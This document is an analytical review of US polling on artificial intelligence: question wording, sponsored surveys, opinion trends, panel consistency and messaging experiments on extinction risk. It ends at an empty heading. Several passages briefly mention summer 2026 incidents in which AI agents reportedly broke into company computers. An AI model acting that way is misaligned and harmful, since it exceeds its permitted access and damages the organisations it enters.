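Polls on data centres suggest how people who would choose a middle answer respond when there isn't one. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people in February and March 2026 about new data centres in their own area, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% chose "neither". In July, Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reported 62% opposed and 38% in favour, with nobody in between. Opposition had grown by then, but that can't explain why support was also 17 points higher.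 Verasight asked about the whole country, so some of the extra support probably came from people who only mind having a data centre nearby. The rest may well have come from people who would have chosen "neither" if they could.

### Preambles, samples and the meaning of "AI"

Pollsters often explain an unfamiliar issue before asking about it. In 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, YouGov tried three versions of a question about the pause and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% opposed. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 leaders had signed. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" leaders had signed, included the opposing view of other leaders, and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed.

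Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. YouGov's results make this doubtful, because one of its three versions also included a statement of opposition and still got 60% support. The two organisations also used different samples, and 20% of Rethink Priorities' respondents took a neutral position. Support outweighed opposition in every version, though the margin varied.

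Even researchers who try hard to be fair have to decide what to tell respondents. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, began one survey by explaining that some AI programs had broken regulations, given incorrect information and treated some groups unfairly. Respondents also read arguments for and against regulation. But their answers reflect the views of people who had just been given a short lesson on AI's failures, which the general public has not had.

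The details of a scenario can also reverse the result. Slingshot Strategies' respondents leaned against using AI in war in general. When the question described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people were in favour than against, and respondents distinguished between AI that analyses and AI that decides. Campaigners for or against military AI could both find apparent support in that study.

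Results also differ because of sampling. Dreksler and colleagues looked at how 112 studies of attitudes to AI recruited people. Only 18% used random samples like NORC's, 43% recruited online without quotas or statistical adjustments, and the remaining 39% made some effort to correct for who had signed up.

In early 2023, Monmouth University and Rethink Priorities both asked people whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% opposed in January, while Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% opposed in April. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of paid survey-takers, and adjusted its results to match the population. It's unclear how much of the 15-point gap in support came from the samples, because the wording also differed and AI was in the news that spring.

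The word "AI" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University (2026) described it as technology for tasks that humans typically do, such as creating text and images. Monmouth had described "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. In Rethink Priorities' survey two or three months later, 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm.

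Rethink Priorities had offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly either way could say so. That should have increased both totals, but the share expecting harm went down. The frightening description, the different sample or both must therefore have contributed. Changing the label may matter less than describing the technology differently. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people identified much the same applications whether researchers asked about AI, robots or both.

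### More harm than good, but a score of +42

In October 2026, a monitor run by the Harris Poll and Just Capital, an organisation that promotes responsible business, scored AI's effect on people so far at +42. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that same month seemed to contradict this, with 57% of respondents calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good.

Answers can change with the question partly because people's own experience of AI differs from their view of its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. CBS News found the same pattern among workers in September. More of them expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

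But this explains only part of the difference. Even on the ABC poll's personal question, good and bad were almost level, far from +42. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good from AI in their daily lives. Just Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026), however, reports that 66% of 1,000 adults surveyed in January expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years.

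Respondents to that survey also seemed less worried about jobs. Only 30% worried about significant layoffs, whereas 70% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll expected fewer job opportunities. Layoffs are a narrower concern than job opportunities, so the figures don't strictly conflict. Still, Just Capital's questions or sample may produce more optimistic answers than other pollsters get. Its January survey also came before the summer's hacking incidents, although its October score did not.

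The +42 also doesn't show how many people have no clear view, which a company deciding how to talk about AI would want to know. If the figure is the share who call the effect positive minus the share who call it negative, it could mean that 71% are positive and 29% negative, or that 50% are positive, 8% are negative and 42% are neutral or don't know.

The belief that most people expect harm has the same weakness. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose either good or bad. YouGov's August 2025 survey of 1,128 adult citizens let people say that the benefits and drawbacks were about equal, which 20% did, or that they did not know, which 19% did. Only 36% thought the drawbacks were greater, and 25% thought the benefits were. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly 4 in 10 thought AI did more harm than good.

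Among the YouGov respondents who took a side, 59% were negative, almost the same as the 57% in the ABC poll. The surveys were more than a year apart, so the match is partly luck. But it suggests that Americans lean negative about AI and society in both formats, and that negative answers reach a majority only when pollsters leave out options other than positive and negative.

### Reading a sponsored poll

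Campaign groups commission polls to help them win an argument, so their wording and timing are worth checking. In November 2026, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress and the pollster YouGov Blue surveyed 1,000 voters online about Nvidia, the company that makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. The New Republic's *Investigating Nvidia Just Shot Way Up on Dems’ Priority List* reported that 73% supported an investigation into whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, 64% wanted a pause in sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and 65% thought the company's control of the market put the United States at risk.

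Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November, after reports that raised fears of chips leaking to China, and Demand Progress polled voters the following week. That timing would have encouraged worried answers. An investigation is also easy to support, because it requires nothing from respondents and commits nobody to a policy.

The 64% support for a pause in sales is more interesting, since a pause would have a downside. In May 2025, YouGov asked about ending limits on where American AI chips could be sold around the world, as part of a list of policies with no introduction. It found 37% opposed, 30% in favour and 34% not sure. This shows that about a third of Americans had no view on chip exports until someone gave them more information. It doesn't prove Demand Progress wrong, because YouGov's question did not mention China and came well before the scandal.

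In June 2026, another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, got a similar result in a different way, by asking likely voters to choose between restricting chip sales "when national security requires it" and maximising exports. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 64% chose to restrict sales and 25% to maximise them. The first option assumes that security does require restrictions, which opponents of export controls dispute. The same survey gave respondents a one-sentence description of the MATCH Act, a bill to make companies in allied countries follow American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China. After reading it, 63% backed the bill and 23% were still not sure.

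None of the reported Demand Progress questions was about loss of control or extinction. People may want to keep chips from China because they fear a Chinese military advantage, and some of them may want American companies to build more powerful AI as fast as possible.

The clearest warning about sponsored polls comes from a dispute in November 2025 over whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI laws. Three organisations polled Americans within five days. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the industry group TechNet, reported that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy. Demand Progress said in a press release that large majorities of Democratic and independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to fight a ban on state laws.

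YouGov asked 14,928 adults plainly, *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* their own laws. The five answers drew 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%. If they are listed in YouGov's usual order, 34% were in support, 36% were opposed and 30% were not sure. Both sponsors had found a majority on an issue where YouGov found the public about evenly split.

A sponsored poll can still be informative when the same people answer two similar questions. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), respondents were asked which of two outcomes worried them more, and they split 68% to 21% on regulating AI but 45% to 44% on government regulation of business in general. The sponsor and sample were the same for both questions, so they can't explain why the answers about AI were so much more one-sided.

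### Which findings hold up

A majority supports some form of AI regulation in almost every version of the question, though the questions describe different laws. The lowest figure among these surveys is Monmouth's 55% for a federal agency in January 2023. Two months earlier, a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE had found 82% support for government regulation. The University of Maryland found that 79% favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, even though respondents had just read arguments against regulation. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, using a question that included a warning about slower development.

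In 2026 polls by The Argument, ABC, Politico and Quinnipiac, between 27% and 38% of respondents called extinction likely, rated the risk as high or significant, or were very concerned, even though the polls used different scales and samples. The share giving milder answers varied much more. About a third of Americans therefore seem to take the danger seriously however pollsters ask about it, although different people may make up that third each time.

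Opinions on particular policies are much less dependable. Sponsors' polls found large majorities on chip exports and state AI laws, but when YouGov asked about these issues without an introduction, about a third of respondents were "not sure". Support for a pause also varied from one poll to the next. A legislator who relies on a single poll on any of these policies may mostly be seeing the effect of how the question was written.

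## What repeated surveys show about change and stability

Pollsters can measure change only if they ask the same question each time, and some apparent trends compare answers to different questions. In April 2025, 24% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good for medical advances. In March 2026, 45% told Quinnipiac that it would do more harm than good for health care. These figures don't establish that fear of AI in medicine nearly doubled in a year, because "medical advances" suggests new cures, while "health care" may suggest an insurer's software rejecting a claim.

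Several pollsters have repeated at least one question more carefully. The question most relevant to loss of control comes from the news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos. In their six-day survey that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a yearly survey with Bentley University. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports on a question about concern and excitement that Pew has asked since 2021.

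| Question | Source | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | Reuters, voters | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| Government should not use AI to choose military targets | Reuters, voters | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| More harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44%, April 2025; 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
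| Fewer job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40%, 2023; 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31%, 2025 | 27%, May 2026 |
| Fewer American jobs within 10 years | Gallup | 73%, 2025 | 79%, May 2026 |
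| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 37%, November 2021; 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Fewer American jobs within 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| Negative impact on the country | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
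| Oppose new data centres nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that Pew worded its 2021 question differently from later ones, opening with a short definition and referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The answer options were the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend. The change of wording may explain a few points of the 15-point rise since 2021, but probably not most of it.

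### Worry rose, eased and rose again

The best early baseline is a 2018 survey reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *General attitudes toward AI* (2019), in which 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Another 28% took neither side and 10% did not know, so almost four in ten had no position even after reading a definition of AI and five examples of its uses. Only 12% expected very advanced AI to have an extremely bad effect, possibly human extinction. Respondents rated harm from AI over the next ten years among the less likely and less serious of the global risks they were asked about.

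Zhang and Dafoe also cite a Northeastern University and Gallup survey in which 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years and 23% expected a negative one. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 42% called AI good for society. The questions differed, but neither set of results includes a middle answer, and wording alone is unlikely to explain the 35-point difference.

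For people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern in Pew's series came between 2021 and 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared national samples from late 2021 and spring 2023 and also found that people felt significantly more threatened by AI in the later survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. Among adults under 30, concern in Pew's series kept rising after 2023 and reached 55% in 2026, a majority for the first time.

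Opinion then became more favorable to AI on some questions. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026), a sociologist at Stony Brook University, found a similar improvement at first, using a very different method. Since April 2024 he has surveyed 11 new people every day, asking how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and scored their answers from −3 to +3. Average support rose by about 0.4 points a year until the spring of 2025 (his best estimate is 18 April, give or take a few weeks), then fell by about 1 point a year.

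Two months after that date, PR Newswire's *New Study by Dr. Jason Jeffrey Jones Tracks Daily Support for AI* (2025) announced that the public was increasingly supportive of AI development. That was true of its data, which ended in April. Jones now predicts that average support will be almost exactly zero in December 2026 and negative in 2027, although he admits that extending the current trend this way may be unwise.

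Jones's published results run to the end of May 2026 and cover 8,551 people. Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones gives a margin of about 0.05 on each figure, which looks too small for a sample of roughly 330 people. His comparison of men and women implies a spread of answers that suggests a margin closer to 0.18. Even with the wider margin, the fall is too large to be chance. The average respondent in the last 30 days still leaned slightly in favour of development.

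Jones recruits through Prolific, which anyone can join. Roser excludes such samples because they can be badly wrong, and cites a poll of this kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%. Bias matters less when measuring change, as long as it stays about the same. Random samples confirm the turn. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents who saw more harm than good in AI rose by 8 points in Gallup's survey and by 11 in Quinnipiac's.

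The breakdown of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise suggests that many people were forming a view for the first time. From April 2025 to March 2026, the share with no opinion on AI's effect on their daily lives fell 7 points, from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell 4 points, from 38% to 34%. Together, these losses equal the 11 points that the negative side gained. The simplest explanation is that most of the new pessimists previously had no opinion, but the totals don't prove it, since people may also have moved between the answers in ways that cancelled out.

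Random answering would not produce such a shift, but new considerations in the news could, as Zaller and Feldman argued. Jones found some evidence of such considerations when he invited respondents to explain their answers, which nearly 6,000 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year.

Expectations about jobs also got worse, though the size of the change depends heavily on the pollster. The share expecting AI to reduce employment rose by 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, by 6 points in Gallup's over a year, and by 7 points in Pew's over two years. CBS News (2026) reported in May that a majority expected fewer jobs, as a majority had throughout the previous year.

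People have also become more worried about their own jobs. In April 2025, 21% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, about the same as in May 2023. By March 2026, the share was 30%. A campaigner who saw only the first two results would have thought opinion on this was settled.

### The demand for control is older than the worry

Attitudes to regulation have changed much less. The table shows increases of 5 points for Quinnipiac and 3 for Annenberg, and Annenberg's is within the margin of error. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management and only 6% disagreed. The statement was easy to agree with, since few people would argue for careless management. Still, people gave these answers four years before ChatGPT, at a time when more of them supported AI development than opposed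 it.

People already wanted AI managed carefully when few of them expected it to do great harm, so campaigns since then probably did not create that preference, and warnings about extinction can't have been necessary for it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass a law, but it also suggests that support for regulation is weak evidence that people fear AI.

The recent rise in pessimism doesn't seem to depend on people learning more about AI, either. In April 2025, 47% told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 45% in March 2026, although the share using AI to research topics they were curious about had grown from 37% to 51%. Gallup, however, found that the share who called themselves knowledgeable rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Both polls relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, which may be inaccurate. These results give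 little support to the idea that people must be taught about AI before they will worry about it.

### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed opinion

Most of the survey series end too early to show how people reacted to the AI break-ins and training pauses reported between July and September 2026. Jones's published data end on 31 May, Gallup interviewed people from 4 to 11 May, and Pew finished on 28 June. Annenberg finished on 19 July, before most of the news. Only Quinnipiac and Reuters have repeated a question since.

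Quinnipiac found no increase in pessimism about AI. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in late September. With samples of this size, chance could produce a difference of almost 5 points in either direction, so a real rise of up to about 3 points may have gone undetected, but a rise of 10 points would have shown up.

But the question was about daily life. Someone could read about AI agents breaking into a company's computers, conclude that the technology is dangerous and still expect it to do them more good than harm at work. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been a much better test, but there is no earlier figure to compare with the 73% result. The same is true of the CBS News finding that most people worry about AI models acting on their own.

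Reuters did ask about AI getting out of control, and found almost no change since August 2025. However, its two polls were 14 months apart, long enough for opinion to have shifted and returned. Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, but in between it fell by 9 points and recovered. Fear of losing control could likewise have eased during late 2025 and returned to its earlier level after the hacking in July.

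Reuters' yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how worried people are. A voter who said yes in 2025 and then became more alarmed could only say yes again in 2026. The incidents may have made people who were already worried more certain, or made AI a higher priority for them, without changing the 62%.

Opposition to AI choosing military targets did rise, from 49% to 57%. The break-ins could have contributed, since they gave people a reason to doubt that AI agents stay within their instructions. But military AI had been in the news for other reasons, and 51% of adults already opposed using AI to select targets when Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March. Reuters did not repeat its question between August 2025 and October 2026, so it is unclear how much of the increase came before July.

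The main evidence on the other side is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. The timing fits a reaction to the summer's news, but it also fits the existing trend, because concern had been growing since the spring of 2025 by several measures.

Jones could provide a better answer, because his survey has continued every day and he plans to run it until at least June 2027. It would have reached about 1,000 people between July and September. Support was already falling by roughly a quarter of a point every three months, so the survey could show an effect of the incidents only if support then fell noticeably faster. Even then, the survey measures support for developing AI, which is only indirectly related to fear of losing control.

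The evidence so far suggests that the incidents did not cause a large, general turn against AI. Their effects on fears about control and on salience, which matters more for mobilisation, are unknown.

### What a steady total can hide

Even without any missing months, a steady total would not show that individuals had kept the same opinion, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In Gallup's surveys, the share of all adults who saw more harm than good was almost identical in 2023 and 2026, but among adults under 30 it rose from 30% to 47%. If adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 43% to 37%.

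Individuals can also change their answers without changing the total. Suppose Ipsos had interviewed the same voters in August 2025 and October 2026, and 62% had said yes each time to the question about losing control. Everyone might have given the same answer twice. At the other extreme, all of the 38% who first said no might have switched to yes while an equal number switched from yes to no, so that only 24% repeated their answer.

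A high repeat rate can also be misleading, because people repeat themselves by chance. If everyone answered at random with a 62% probability of saying yes, the share giving the same answer twice would be:

0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53

If no one had an opinion and everyone answered at random, 53% of the sample would still repeat their answer, so a useful measure of consistency starts from 53%. A repeat rate of 76% would be 23 points above chance out of a possible 47, or about halfway between random answering and perfect consistency. In the simplest model, about half of the voters would have a fixed view and the rest would be guessing.

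In that example, about 30% of voters would say yes every time, and another 32% happened to say yes this time. A campaign that tried to mobilise all 62% a year later would find that many of the second group no longer agreed. The 30% and 32% figures depend on the invented repeat rate of 76%, so they are not estimates of real opinion.

The halfway result also would not prove that half of the public has no view. In Jenke and King's experiments, an average of only 77% of people repeated their answer within minutes. If 76% repeated an answer after 14 months, ordinary randomness in survey answers might account for nearly all of the switching. Researchers would need to ask some people the question twice in the same interview to find out how much of the later switching was a real change of mind.

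### The people Annenberg interviewed twice

Among these sources, only the Annenberg Public Policy Center has panel data on how consistently individual Americans answer questions about AI. It surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. It repeated five questions: how much they had heard about AI, how often they used it, what impact they expected it to have on the country over ten years, whether the government had done enough to regulate it, and whether they supported new data centres in their area.

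Annenberg published the correlation between people's first and second answers for four of the five. A correlation of 1 means the first answer predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

| Question | Correlation between interviews | People included |
|---|---|---|
| How often they use AI | 0.66 | 1,237 |
| Expected impact on the country | 0.64 | 1,089 |
| How much they have heard about AI | 0.56 | 1,240 |
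| New data centres in their area | 0.55 | 1,241 |

The correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected impact is fairly high. If we again assume that some people have a fixed view and everyone else picks an answer at random, the correlation equals the share with a fixed view, which would be almost two-thirds. The same kind of calculation gives about 30% for Converse's typical question. But his interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's only about four months, so Americans' opinions on AI may not be firmer than the ones he studied.

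The figure also leaves out 152 panel members, probably because they were unsure in at least one interview. Those are the people most likely to have no opinion. If they are all counted as having no fixed view, the share with a fixed view falls to about 56%.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the question, as Achen argued about earlier surveys. Someone whose expectations fall between "somewhat" and "very" negative could choose differently each time. The answers about AI use partly support his argument. People were asked a factual question about how often they had used the technology in the last month, yet their answers were hardly more consistent than their predictions about AI's impact. Some people's habits must have changed, but some had probably just guessed differently.

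Two rounds of interviews are not enough to settle this. A third round with the same people would let Annenberg repeat Converse's test for gradual changes of mind.

In its panel, opposition to data centres rose quickly, by an average of 12.5 points (plus or minus about 3.5) among people interviewed both times. Over the same months, the share of them expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly. The correlation between people's first and second answers on data centres was also the lowest of the four. If everyone had become more hostile by the same amount, that correlation would not have been lowered. So people must have changed by different amounts, and some may have become more favourable while most became more hostile.

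Other pollsters saw the same trend. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported in July that support for data centers had fallen sharply among Americans as a whole. Opposition in Quinnipiac's polls grew from 65% in March to 72% in September. In *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First argued that the increase reflected growing concern about AI in general.

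Annenberg's panel counts against that explanation, at least up to mid-July. If general concern had been driving the opposition, expectations about AI's impact should have become more negative too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and decisions by New York and Texas to pause permits for large data centres. Local disputes over particular buildings seem a more likely cause. The rise in opposition also suggests that today's policy opinions could change, since many people took a side within four months once there was a decision to argue about.

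The panel doesn't show whether individuals kept the same views on loss of control or extinction, because Annenberg did not ask about either. For regulation, it published the average change but no correlation, and it did not report how many people gave exactly the same answer twice. The main thing missing from the evidence is a panel that asked the same people the same question about losing control of AI before and after the summer of 2026. Without one, the steady 62% could reflect either a majority that has made up its mind or a much smaller core plus people who change their answers.

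Pew may be able to fill part of the gap. It draws its samples from a standing panel, so some members have presumably answered its question about concern and excitement more than once, although its reports give only totals. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, analysed eight AI questions that Pew asked in 2024 and noted that earlier surveys of the panel had few comparable sets. They found about five groups of respondents, which differed in how answers to the questions were related. The two largest groups each made up more than a third of the sample. If the groups also differ in how consistently they answer, an average correlation for the whole public would hide that too.

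## What happens when people are given arguments about AI risk

Annenberg's panel showed that many Americans changed their answers about AI during 2026, but not why. Experiments can test whether an argument changes people's answers by randomly assigning some people to receive it and comparing them with a control group who don't. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so any larger difference in their answers must come from the argument. People who have already formed an opinion should change their answers little, especially when the argument contradicts that opinion.

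### One sentence compared with a full article

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a 2021 experiment on a nationally representative American sample. Some people read a sentence about AI making people safer and improving their lives, and others read one about AI disrupting lives and possibly ending humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the alarming one and 58% among people who read neither. Showing people pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film machines made no difference.

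In May 2024, researchers tested much longer messages on an online panel that matched the American population on age, gender, education, region and race. A control group of 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. Another 829 also read a 426-word imitation news article on how AI would improve health care, public safety, education and work. A third group of 877 read a pessimistic article of similar length on the same subjects, which included a warning that students might stop learning to write.

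The gloomy article lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the cheerful one raised it by 0.24. The larger effect is about 11% of the distance from strong opposition to strong support. That is a lot for one article, and it suggests that many people had not settled their view of AI development in 2024.

Opinion on regulation moved much less. The gloomy article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21, perhaps because many had already rated it highly and had little room to go higher. The cheerful article made people keener on AI but did not significantly lower the importance they gave to regulation, even though they had plenty of room to lower it. This fits the finding that Americans wanted AI managed carefully years before most of them worried about it.

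The cheerful article praised AI but did not argue against regulation, so it was a weak test of whether support for regulation can fall. In another online experiment, people who read favourable claims about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Support for regulation can therefore fall, at least when the message removes a specific reason for it.

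The gloomy article also made people more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones, by 0.22 on the same kind of scale, a side effect that a campaign might not want.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which may have made the groups less comparable. The control group had no article to read, so impatient people could stay in it while being dropped from the other two groups. The results also apply only to people who spent at least that long on an article, whereas a campaign's audience includes people who scroll past.

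### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Nobody took part in more than one study.

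Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' messages would differ in content but not in tone. Participants in Study 1 then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in Study 2 instead rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in Study 3 rated capability, likelihood and impact.

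The table shows the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
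| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7% of the scale in Study 1. Even this effect depended partly on the response scale. In Study 3, it was about 6% of the range on a five-point scale but only 3% on a ten-point scale, and the smaller effect was no longer significant after the adjustment.

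The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in Study 3, but all the participants there were American, so that study would not have shown an effect confined to Britons. Chance seems a more likely explanation for the fall. If anything, the same headlines made people in Study 2 think present harms more probable, which also counts against distraction.

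Participants in Study 3 also rated present harms well above existential ones, both for AI's capability to cause them and for their likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This agrees with the polls in which people call extinction serious but are reluctant to call it likely.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepted the result but objected that Hoes, when announcing it, had called extinction risk "sci-fi doom". It also pointed out that the phrase suggests any bias she had would have been against her own finding.

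Talk of extinction could still distract institutions from AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, treats the experiments as evidence that such talk doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature with time for only one AI bill could drop the section on biased hiring software even if voters cared about the issue as much as before.

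The evidence for that kind of distraction is also disputed. A common argument is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the rapid development that followed caused the worry about extinction. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show which explanation is right.

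Hoes and Gilardi's article is about beliefs and does not show whether the headlines made anyone act. They asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article does not report how many signed.

### Messages that people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues base their case against extinction messages partly on a test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The test included three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

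Messages about jobs, which the paper closely associates with high economic anxiety, did best, and messages about children were also highly effective. Messages about extinction risk did worst overall, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper therefore concludes that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

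However, the test measured appeal, not persuasion. Someone already worried about her job may well choose the message about jobs, even though she already believes it. The test had no control group and did not compare people's opinions before and after reading. MaxDiff scores are also relative, so one theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages would change people's minds.

People can find an argument compelling and still move away from its conclusion. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace (2024) describes a survey of around 570 Americans that she ran with Nathan Young for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or something similar, showed them an argument, then asked again. In the first round, many people said they found the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate.

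The two results on extinction messages are therefore compatible. Headlines about extinction can make people see it as somewhat more possible, even if it is the last reason they would choose for signing a petition. Neither team has shown which message produces more signatures.

Trippenbach and colleagues did ask about action in focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This is awkward for the researchers' own recommendation, because the best-performing theme may be one that people treat as a private problem.

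The paper also cites psychological barriers, namely the fear of death, the lack of a personal connection, and people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which makes a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised belief in the risk, so these barriers do not seem to make people reject such messages outright. They may mainly keep people who believe in the risk from acting on it.

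Internet searches offer some evidence that concrete stories get people's attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the Center for AI Safety's statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is only one episode, and the searches may have come from journalists or students rather than alarmed parents.

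*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post with a similar argument, adds that stories need someone to rescue if they are to move people to act, and extinction leaves nobody. It claims that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years despite more warnings about extinction, and credits the figures to the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work there, describe concern as steady at around 60%. Reuters' steady results also make a drop that large hard to believe.

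The other two authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Campaigners have good reason to find out which messages work, so these jobs don't discredit the ranking. But the authors also use the paper to argue for the strategy they promote, and their claim to show what "truly drive[s] action" goes well beyond what the test measured.

Some campaign researchers combine near and distant dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to react continuously to messages. The firm recommends starting with problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face hack, and finishing with future catastrophes. This order appealed to men and women on both sides. Researchers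 could easily test it properly by giving random groups the same material in different orders and comparing them with people who saw none of it.

### Impressive results without a control group

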